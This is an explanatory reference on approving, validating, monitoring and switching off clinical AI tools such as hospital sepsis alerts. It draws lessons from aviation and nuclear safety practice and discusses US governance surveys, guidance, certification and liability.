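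The nuclear industry's most useful practice for medicine is testing major control-room changes with licensed operators. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, operators believed that a relief valve had closed because a light had gone out. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close, and the valve was stuck open. US guidance now calls for major control-room changes to go through integrated system validation, in which crews of operators work in a full simulator through routine tasks, accidents and failures of the new equipment. Observers measure whether the crews complete critical tasks in time, how well they understand the state of the plant, and how heavy their workload is. The designers set the pass marks in advance.

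Nuclear plants routinely do this kind of joint performance testing when they change a control room. A hospital could run a small version in a training ward, with an actor or mannequin as the patient, other patients competing for the nurse's attention, and a sepsis score that stays low for a patient who is deteriorating.

### What medicine could borrow

| | Aviation | Driving in the US | Nuclear power | Medicine |
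|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who argues that it is safe? | The aircraft maker | The developer, often voluntarily | The plant operator | The developer and, in England, the hospital |
| Who reviews the argument? | The regulator, from early in development | Federal regulators, usually late, and some states | The regulator | The FDA or a notified body, if the tool is a device |
| Are users tested in simulators? | Yes, pilots | There is no driver to test | Yes, whole crews | Sometimes, but rarely on the AI's own mistakes |
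| Who investigates incidents? | Independent national investigators | The regulator, and independent investigators for some crashes | The operator and the regulator | Usually the hospital or the developer |

In the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US expert committee points out that much AI for medical imaging only advises a doctor, who remains responsible for the patient's safety. In many other safety-critical fields, the developer has to show before deployment that the system is safe without relying on someone to step in. The committee wants manufacturers to demonstrate safety before broad use, instead of leaving regulators to investigate after accidents.

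Medicine cannot copy all of this. Airliners of one type are nearly identical, but two hospitals with the same sepsis alert can differ in patients, records and staffing, as the threefold differences in sepsis rates among Epic's customers show. A nuclear plant has a handful of crews to test, while a large hospital has thousands of nurses and perhaps dozens of AI tools. Delay also does more harm in medicine, because people are already dying of the conditions the tools are meant to catch. Requiring one failure per billion uses would keep out tools that could save many lives.

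Healthcare could adopt two practices from these industries at a reasonable cost. A hospital can test a sample of staff on the few tools whose errors could kill, and outside investigators can examine the most serious incidents and share the findings with every user of the product. Airlines learn from each other's crashes partly because the investigators did not build, buy or approve the aircraft.

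### When the author wants the answer to be yes

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel reached an exposed hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). The aircraft had a safety case, but Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that it had missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". He concluded that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented the loss.

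The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She also objects to safety cases that engineers write after finishing the design, or only to satisfy a paperwork requirement. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a discussion on a system safety mailing list, a critic of safety cases added that reviewers have the same bias, and argued that detailed rules based on past accidents would work better. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to keep the bias out.

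Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, deny that engineers always write them at the end of development, but find the concern about bias credible. There is little evidence on how safety cases affect safety. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) said that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson called this a "bold statement" in his review of the paper. Offshore drilling is dangerous under any rules, so the comparison cannot show that safety cases made it more dangerous. Detailed rules also work best where there is a long history of accidents to learn from, which clinical AI does not have.

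In his Nimrod review, Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with shorter "risk cases". These were meant to be succinct, proportionate and written in-house, among other qualities listed in Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*. The UK Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, according to Feakins and colleagues. Shorter documents with a new name would not have helped much, since their authors could be just as biased.

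Hawkins's remedy is to make authors record the challenges to each claim and how they answered them. This is better because a reader can see whether the challenges were serious, but the author still chooses which ones to include. A hospital could pay two clinicians and an engineer who had no part in the purchase to write the case against the tool. They would have the same data and a few weeks to find patients the tool would harm. The group that decides on deployment would read both cases. This would not remove bias, but someone would be trying hard to find hazards that an author seeking reassurance might miss.

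The timing of a safety case matters as much. Feakins and colleagues note that airliners are safe because of decisions engineers make throughout development, and that crash-free test flights are only part of the evidence. A hospital usually buys a finished product, so it cannot change the decisions made during development. But it can ask for the developer's safety case, including any unresolved doubts, and draft its own before signing the contract, while it can still insist on changes or refuse to buy.

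## Approving, monitoring and stopping a tool in a hospital

Even when a sepsis alert has a good safety case, a hospital needs someone with the authority to approve it, monitor it and switch it off if it stops working. At 66% of US hospitals that use predictive AI, such as risk scores, a dedicated committee or task force shares responsibility for evaluating it, according to the government survey report *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025).

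### From request to approval

In a useful request for the alert, the director of nursing first describes the problem, for example that nurses recognize only 70% of sepsis cases in time, and then compares the alert with other remedies, such as more frequent observations. The director also names an owner, a senior clinician who is responsible for the tool as long as the hospital uses it, because a committee that meets once a month would not notice promptly if the alerts stopped.

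Two academic health systems have published accounts of how they review AI tools. *A framework for the oversight and local deployment of safe and high-quality prediction models* (Bedoya et al., 2022) describes how Duke Health takes a model through development, silent evaluation, a test of effectiveness and general use, with checks between phases. Duke started in January 2021 and was managing 52 models by the time of the paper. At Stanford Health Care, a data science team reviews the ethics of a proposed tool, simulates its usefulness and projects its costs. *Standing on FURM Ground* (Callahan et al., 2024) reports that two of the first six tools the team assessed had moved on to planning and implementation.

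Simulating a tool's usefulness can reveal problems that accuracy tests miss. Suppose a tool flags 30 patients a day who need a follow-up call after going home, but the nurses can make only 18 calls. Then 40% of the flagged patients get no call, however accurate the tool is, and the hospital might do better to hire another nurse.

The committee then questions the vendor. The first three questions below come from *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, guidance that the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published in September 2025. The Joint Commission accredits most US hospitals, and CHAI is a nonprofit whose members include health systems and technology companies.

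- How did you test the tool for this intended use?
- Will you adjust it or validate it on a sample that represents our patients?
- How did you look for bias, and in which groups?
- How often do users follow the tool when it is wrong?
- Which customers have switched it off, and why?
- Who can change the model, and how will we find out?

Local validation comes next. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models for advance care planning* (Lu et al., 2022) reports how long Stanford researchers took to audit two models that identify patients who may need to discuss end-of-life care. The researchers compared the models' outputs with clinicians' expectations about whether patients would die. Among general hospital patients, Epic's model had a sensitivity of 20%, against 69% for a model built at Stanford, though the Stanford model also flagged over three times as many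 patients.

The audit took 115 person-hours spread over eight to ten months. That is about three weeks of full-time work for one person, so a hospital could probably finish much sooner by arranging data access in advance. At the same rate, auditing Duke's 52 models once would take about 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of one person's time. Published figures for the full cost of approving and monitoring a tool are scarce.

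After a silent trial, the hospital tests the workflow. *Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System* (Borycki, Peute and colleagues, 2025) explains that conventional software testing misses errors that appear only under real working conditions. For example, the alert may go to the phone of a nurse who is on a break. Training should use examples of the alert's mistakes, and the hospital should test staff afterwards, since even 20 hours of training did not prevent overreliance among doctors in Pakistan.

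If the committee approves the alert, it should set conditions:

> The committee approves the alert for adults on six medical and surgical wards, in version 4.2 with a threshold of 30%, for 12 months. The deputy director of nursing owns the alert. The owner or the night manager may switch it off without asking the committee. Any new version, threshold or ward needs a new approval.

The time limit matters because tools otherwise tend to stay on by default. An end date means the owner has to produce evidence that the alert is still useful enough to keep.

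### How many hospitals check their own results

A 2025 study by Paige Nong and colleagues in *Health Affairs*, based on a 2023 survey, found that about 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, Healthcare Dive reports. Hospitals were less likely to test models used for outpatient follow-up or billing than those that predict risks for inpatients. According to Fierce Healthcare, the researchers thought this might reflect a mistaken belief that administrative tools are less risky.

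Chang and colleagues found some improvement by 2024.

| Hospitals that use predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested at least some models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Tested at least some models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Monitored all or most models after introducing them | Not asked | 58% |
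| Monitored at least some models after introducing them | Not asked | 79% |

Nong's figures are close to those for "all or most" models in 2023. The 82% for 2024 includes hospitals that tested only some of their models, such as two of 15, so the gap between it and Nong's figures doesn't show that testing rose sharply.

The table may overstate how well hospitals test their models, because hospitals reported on themselves, only about half of those invited took part, and a single calculation on old records could count as a test. In 2024, 15% did not know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether anyone had tested them for bias. About three-quarters shared responsibility for evaluation among several groups, which can bring in useful expertise but can also lead each group to assume that another has done the work.

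Generative AI has since spread much faster. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. Ambient scribes were the most common use, at 73% of hospitals. There appear to be no national figures on how many hospitals test these tools on their own consultations.

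### Why small hospitals do less

Nong and colleagues found that hospitals were more likely to test their models if they had high operating margins, belonged to larger health systems or built their own models. Nong said the growing gap between hospitals "threatens equitable treatment and patient safety", according to the University of Minnesota.

Cost is part of the reason, because auditing a model takes about as many hours in a 25-bed hospital as in a 1,000-bed one. CHAI slides for community health centers, published by the New York association CHCANYS, list limited IT, small compliance teams, staff turnover and weak bargaining power with vendors. Small hospitals often face the same problems.

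A small hospital also has too few patients to measure a tool's accuracy precisely. If 12 patients a year develop sepsis and the alert catches seven, its true sensitivity could be from about 32% to 81%. Collecting 100 cases would take more than eight years, and by then the vendor would have replaced the model. The review *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* likewise found that limited and poor-quality data make evaluations of predictive models in rural areas less robust.

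Money and training alone would not solve the problem, because each small hospital has only about 12 sepsis cases a year. Twenty such hospitals that pooled their results would have 240 cases a year, enough to measure sensitivity to within about 6 percentage points. Each hospital would still have to check that its data reached the software correctly and that its nurses responded to its alerts, but neither check needs many sepsis cases.

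### What the Joint Commission and CHAI ask for

The 2025 guidance has seven elements: policies and governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, ongoing monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. It recommends that hospitals match monitoring to risk, checking tools that inform or drive clinical decisions more often than those that help with paperwork. It also recommends using existing safety and quality teams where possible, which is sensible for a hospital that can't afford a separate AI department.

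The guidance sets no pass marks, sample sizes or rules for suspending a tool. It also does not require a hospital to compare how well staff make decisions with and without the tool. A hospital could follow all seven elements and still not know whether its nurses catch the alert's mistakes.

CHAI followed the guidance with eight detailed playbooks in late May 2026, and the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification days later. More than 100 healthcare organizations helped develop the playbooks, which cover subjects such as managing vendors and assessing risk (Healthcare Innovation, *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*). Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey was the first organization to earn the certification (Hughes, 2026, *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*). The Joint Commission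 says the program should work for small rural clinics as well as major health systems.

None of this is binding. A hospital can be certified without Joint Commission accreditation, and the certification does not validate individual tools (Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*). A certificate therefore shows that a hospital has a process for managing AI, but a tool such as its sepsis alert may still not work. Voluntary standards can become binding if insurers or business partners write them into contracts, and lawyers may cite them in court to argue that a hospital was careless.

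Some related duties are binding. Hospitals must follow federal privacy law when they share patient data with a vendor. A 2024 federal anti-discrimination rule also requires hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce the risk of discrimination from tools that support decisions about patients. The rule doesn't require them to test the tools' accuracy.

The American College of Radiology has launched an accreditation program that covers how radiology facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI. It will start with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*).

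### The plan for assurance laboratories

An independent laboratory could do some of the testing that small hospitals cannot. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*, by Shah, Halamka and colleagues (*JAMA*, December 2023), proposed a public-private network that would test models on data from varied groups of patients and share the results. Officials from the FDA and the health department's technology office co-wrote the paper. CHAI took up the idea and in 2024 published a draft framework for certifying laboratories.

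Critics, including Republican members of Congress in 2024, worried about conflicts of interest. CHAI's members include large academic hospitals and technology companies that build AI, and some of them might have run laboratories that tested their competitors' products. Startups might also struggle to pay for tests that large companies could afford.

Laboratory results may also not apply to a particular hospital. Four health systems needed thresholds from 14 to 37 to get the same sensitivity from one sepsis model, so a laboratory's figure would have been wrong for at least some of them. A laboratory that tests only the software would learn nothing about the people who use it.

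Laboratories can still be useful despite these objections. A laboratory could reject a model that performs poorly everywhere, so that hundreds of hospitals don't each have to discover the problem. It could also run tests with nurses from several hospitals. To reduce conflicts of interest, the government or a group of hospitals, rather than the vendor, could choose the laboratory and pay for the tests.

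The plan has lost momentum. Senior health officials in the Trump administration criticized CHAI in 2025 and said the group did not speak for the government. CHAI's most visible work since then has been guidance for hospitals, and no national network of laboratories appears to be operating.

### Limits and a stop rule

Once the alert is live, its owner monitors inputs, outputs, overrides, outcomes and incidents. The table continues the invented safety case, in which the wards have 400 sepsis cases a year and the alert catches 240 of them. In the silent trial, the alert raised about 100 alarms a month, of which 20 were correct.

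| What the owner monitors | Expected | Investigate | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs: patients with no usable score | 5% | Over 8% in a week | Over 20% on any day |
| Outputs: alarms per week | 23 | Under 9 or over 37 | Over 60 |
| Overrides: alarms that nurses dismiss without examining the patient | 10% | Over 20% in a month | Over 30% for two months in a row |
| Outcomes: share of the cases the alert misses that nurses recognize in time | 55% | Under 45% over six months | Under 40% over six months |
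| Incidents: scores in the wrong patient's record | None | Any report, even if unconfirmed | One confirmed case |

The limits on weekly alarms allow for chance variation. If alarms occur independently, the standard deviation of the weekly count is roughly the square root of its average, or 4.8 for an average of 23. Limits three standard deviations either side of that average are about 9 and 37. If nothing has changed, the count should fall outside them in only about three weeks in 1,000.

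Narrower limits would catch problems sooner but cause more false alarms. A hospital that checks five measures a week for each of 20 tools makes 5,200 checks a year. At three false alarms per 1,000 checks, it would have about 16 a year. Narrowing the limits to two standard deviations would raise that to about 240, and the people monitoring the tools could learn to ignore the alarms, as nurses do with theirs.

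Overrides are hard to interpret. Nurses who dismiss many alarms may be overworked or may be right, while those who dismiss very few may be relying on the alarms too much. A clinician can help tell these explanations apart by reviewing 20 accepted and 20 dismissed alarms each month.

The stop rule for outcomes comes from the safety case. The alert misses about 80 cases in six months, and the owner switches it off if nurses recognize fewer than 32 of them. If nurses still recognize 55% of missed cases on average, the chance of switching the alert off by mistake is under 1%. If the rate has fallen to 35%, the rule will detect the drop about 80% of the time. Six months is a long wait for patients, so the hospital could also repeat the test on prepared cases every few months to detect overreliance earlier.

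A single hospital will seldom see the rarest failures. If the software puts a score in the wrong record once in 50,000 alarms, a hospital with 1,200 alarms a year can expect to see this about once every 42 years, while 500 such hospitals together can expect to see it 12 times a year. Rare failures like this are the main reason to report incidents to an outside body. In August 2026 ECRI, the patient-safety nonprofit, extended its reporting network to AI errors (Taylor 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Voluntary reports can reveal a problem but not how common it is, because many errors go unreported and nobody knows the total number of uses.

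### Why a successful alarm can look inaccurate

An alarm can seem to become less accurate when staff act on it, because early treatment prevents some of the cases it predicted. In the invented hospital from the start of this reference, the alarm sounded for 360 of 1,000 patients while staff could not see it, and 90 of those 360 developed sepsis. If nurses could act on the alarms and early treatment prevented sepsis in a third of those 90 patients, only 60 of the 360 would develop it.

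| | Staff cannot see the alarms | Staff act on the alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms followed by sepsis | 90 | 60 |
| Alarms not followed by sepsis | 270 | 300 |
| Sepsis without an alarm | 10 | 10 |
| Positive predictive value | 25% | 17% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 86% |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.81 |

All three accuracy figures are lower, although the software has not changed, because the 30 people who avoided sepsis appear in the records as false alarms. A hospital that used positive predictive value as its stop rule could switch off the alert because it had prevented sepsis.

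Retraining the model on these records would make the problem worse, since it would learn that patients like those 30 are safe. In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated this problem with data from about 130,000 intensive-care admissions. Retraining a model once after clinicians had started acting on its predictions lowered its specificity by 9% to 39%.

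An alarm can also appear more accurate because of the care it prompts. Some definitions of sepsis count only patients who get blood cultures and antibiotics, and an alarm prompts doctors to order both. If 30 patients with false alarms met the definition because of these orders, and no sepsis were prevented, the positive predictive value would rise from 25% to 33%. If the alarm also prevented 30 cases of sepsis, the value would stay at 25%, and the hospital could not detect either effect from it.

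The best solution is to compare patients whose nurses see the alarms with similar patients whose nurses do not, which the hospital can do during a gradual rollout. After the rollout, it can track deaths and unplanned moves to intensive care, which depend less on how doctors record sepsis. Clinicians can also review a sample of apparent false alarms to see whether early treatment might have prevented sepsis. The stop rule in the previous table avoids most of the problem because it counts only patients who had no alarm.

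### Switching a tool off

The University of Michigan's hospital withdrew its Epic sepsis alert in April 2020 because alarms had jumped at the start of the pandemic. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) reports that frontline clinicians noticed the spurious alarms and the hospital's AI committee deactivated the model.

Switching off the alert has risks too, because nurses who have used it for two years may check unflagged patients less often and may not know that it is off. The owner should tell every shift that the alert is off, bring back the earlier observation schedule, and watch for missed cases over the following weeks. A planned day without the alert each year would show whether the wards can manage. Before switching the alert back on, the hospital should find the cause of the failure and run another silent trial.

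### Silent updates and contract terms

A vendor can change a tool without telling the hospital. FDA clearance does not prevent this, because some cleared devices can change under a change control plan. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to set up clear communication channels with vendors, so the people monitoring a tool hear about updates that may require an unplanned check.

Hospitals can also rerun stored cases every night, just as developers can to detect changes in a foundation model. An ordinary risk-scoring tool should give the same record the same score every time, so if even one score changes, the software or its settings have changed.

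Generative AI is harder to check because its output varies. Suppose an AI scribe leaves a drug allergy out of 1% of its notes, and an update raises this to 3%. On 200 standard recordings, the average number of omissions would rise from two to six. If the hospital investigates only when there are six or more, it will miss the change about 45% of the time. With 1,000 recordings, the average would rise from 10 to 30, which would be hard to miss.

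A contract can give the hospital the information and the rights it needs:

| Problem | Who can usually detect it first | Useful contract term |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor changes the model | Vendor | 30 days' notice, new test results, and the right to keep the old version for a time |
| The laboratory changes a code | Hospital | A list of every input and what the software does if it is missing |
| The tool fails for a small group of patients | Vendor, by combining customers' data | Results by patient group twice a year |
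| Nurses stop responding | Hospital | Full access to alarm and response logs |
| A score appears in the wrong record | Either | Notice to all customers within 24 hours, and the right to switch off without penalty |

The 2025 guidance recommends audit rights so that hospitals can check how vendors use patient data. Hospitals should ask for similar rights to check performance records. Few small hospitals could negotiate all of this alone, so buying groups or state hospital associations could write standard terms for them.

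### Who should answer for the tool

*ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ATA Action, which lobbies for telehealth organizations, commented on the FDA's generative AI paper in October 2026. Like the provider groups that Vaidya describes, ATA Action called for manufacturers to be accountable.

The providers have a strong case on design faults and model updates. Only the developer can fix these, and a hospital with 12 sepsis cases a year would probably never detect them. If hospitals carried the legal risk, developers would also have less reason to spend money on testing.

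The Joint Commission and CHAI give the hospital a larger role. They call local monitoring "critical" because many tools come from outside developers and may not get consistent external review once in use. If the law made developers solely responsible, hospitals might stop looking for problems that only they can find, such as a ward with too few nurses to answer its alarms.

Each party should therefore be responsible for the problems it is able to detect and fix. Developers should be responsible for the model, its updates and patterns across customers, and hospitals for where they use the tool, how staff respond to it and whether they report failures. Small hospitals should be able to meet part of their duty by sending data to a shared monitoring service. Some injuries will still have several causes, such as a bad update on an understaffed ward, and courts will have to divide the blame.

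### Models that hospitals build themselves

A hospital that is also the developer has both sets of duties. Richwine and colleagues report that 51% of hospitals that used AI in 2025 had tools they had developed themselves. The researchers think most of these were commercial models that hospitals had modified, for example by writing their own prompts. A hospital that does this may not think of itself as a developer, but its changes can make the vendor's test results irrelevant.

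Scott Gottlieb proposed separate rules in *JAMA Health Forum* for models that academic medical centers develop and use themselves. Three experts who spoke to RAPS supported the plan.

An academic hospital can build a model for its own patients, monitor it closely and fix it within days. If it needed FDA clearance for every model, it might leave useful ones unused. Hospital laboratories have a similar dispute with the FDA over tests they develop for their own patients. In 2024 the agency issued a rule to phase in device requirements for those tests, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2025.

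An institution that builds a model, approves it and benefits from its success has a conflict of interest, and its committee members may be reluctant to reject a colleague's work. Most hospitals that can now modify a commercial model also have far less expertise than Duke and Stanford. A reasonable law could let hospitals use low-risk models after internal review, but require outside reviewers for any model whose errors could kill. It could also require hospitals to register these models publicly and report serious incidents. If a hospital gave its model to another health system, the usual rules for developers should apply, because the people who built it would no longer be there to notice when it failed.
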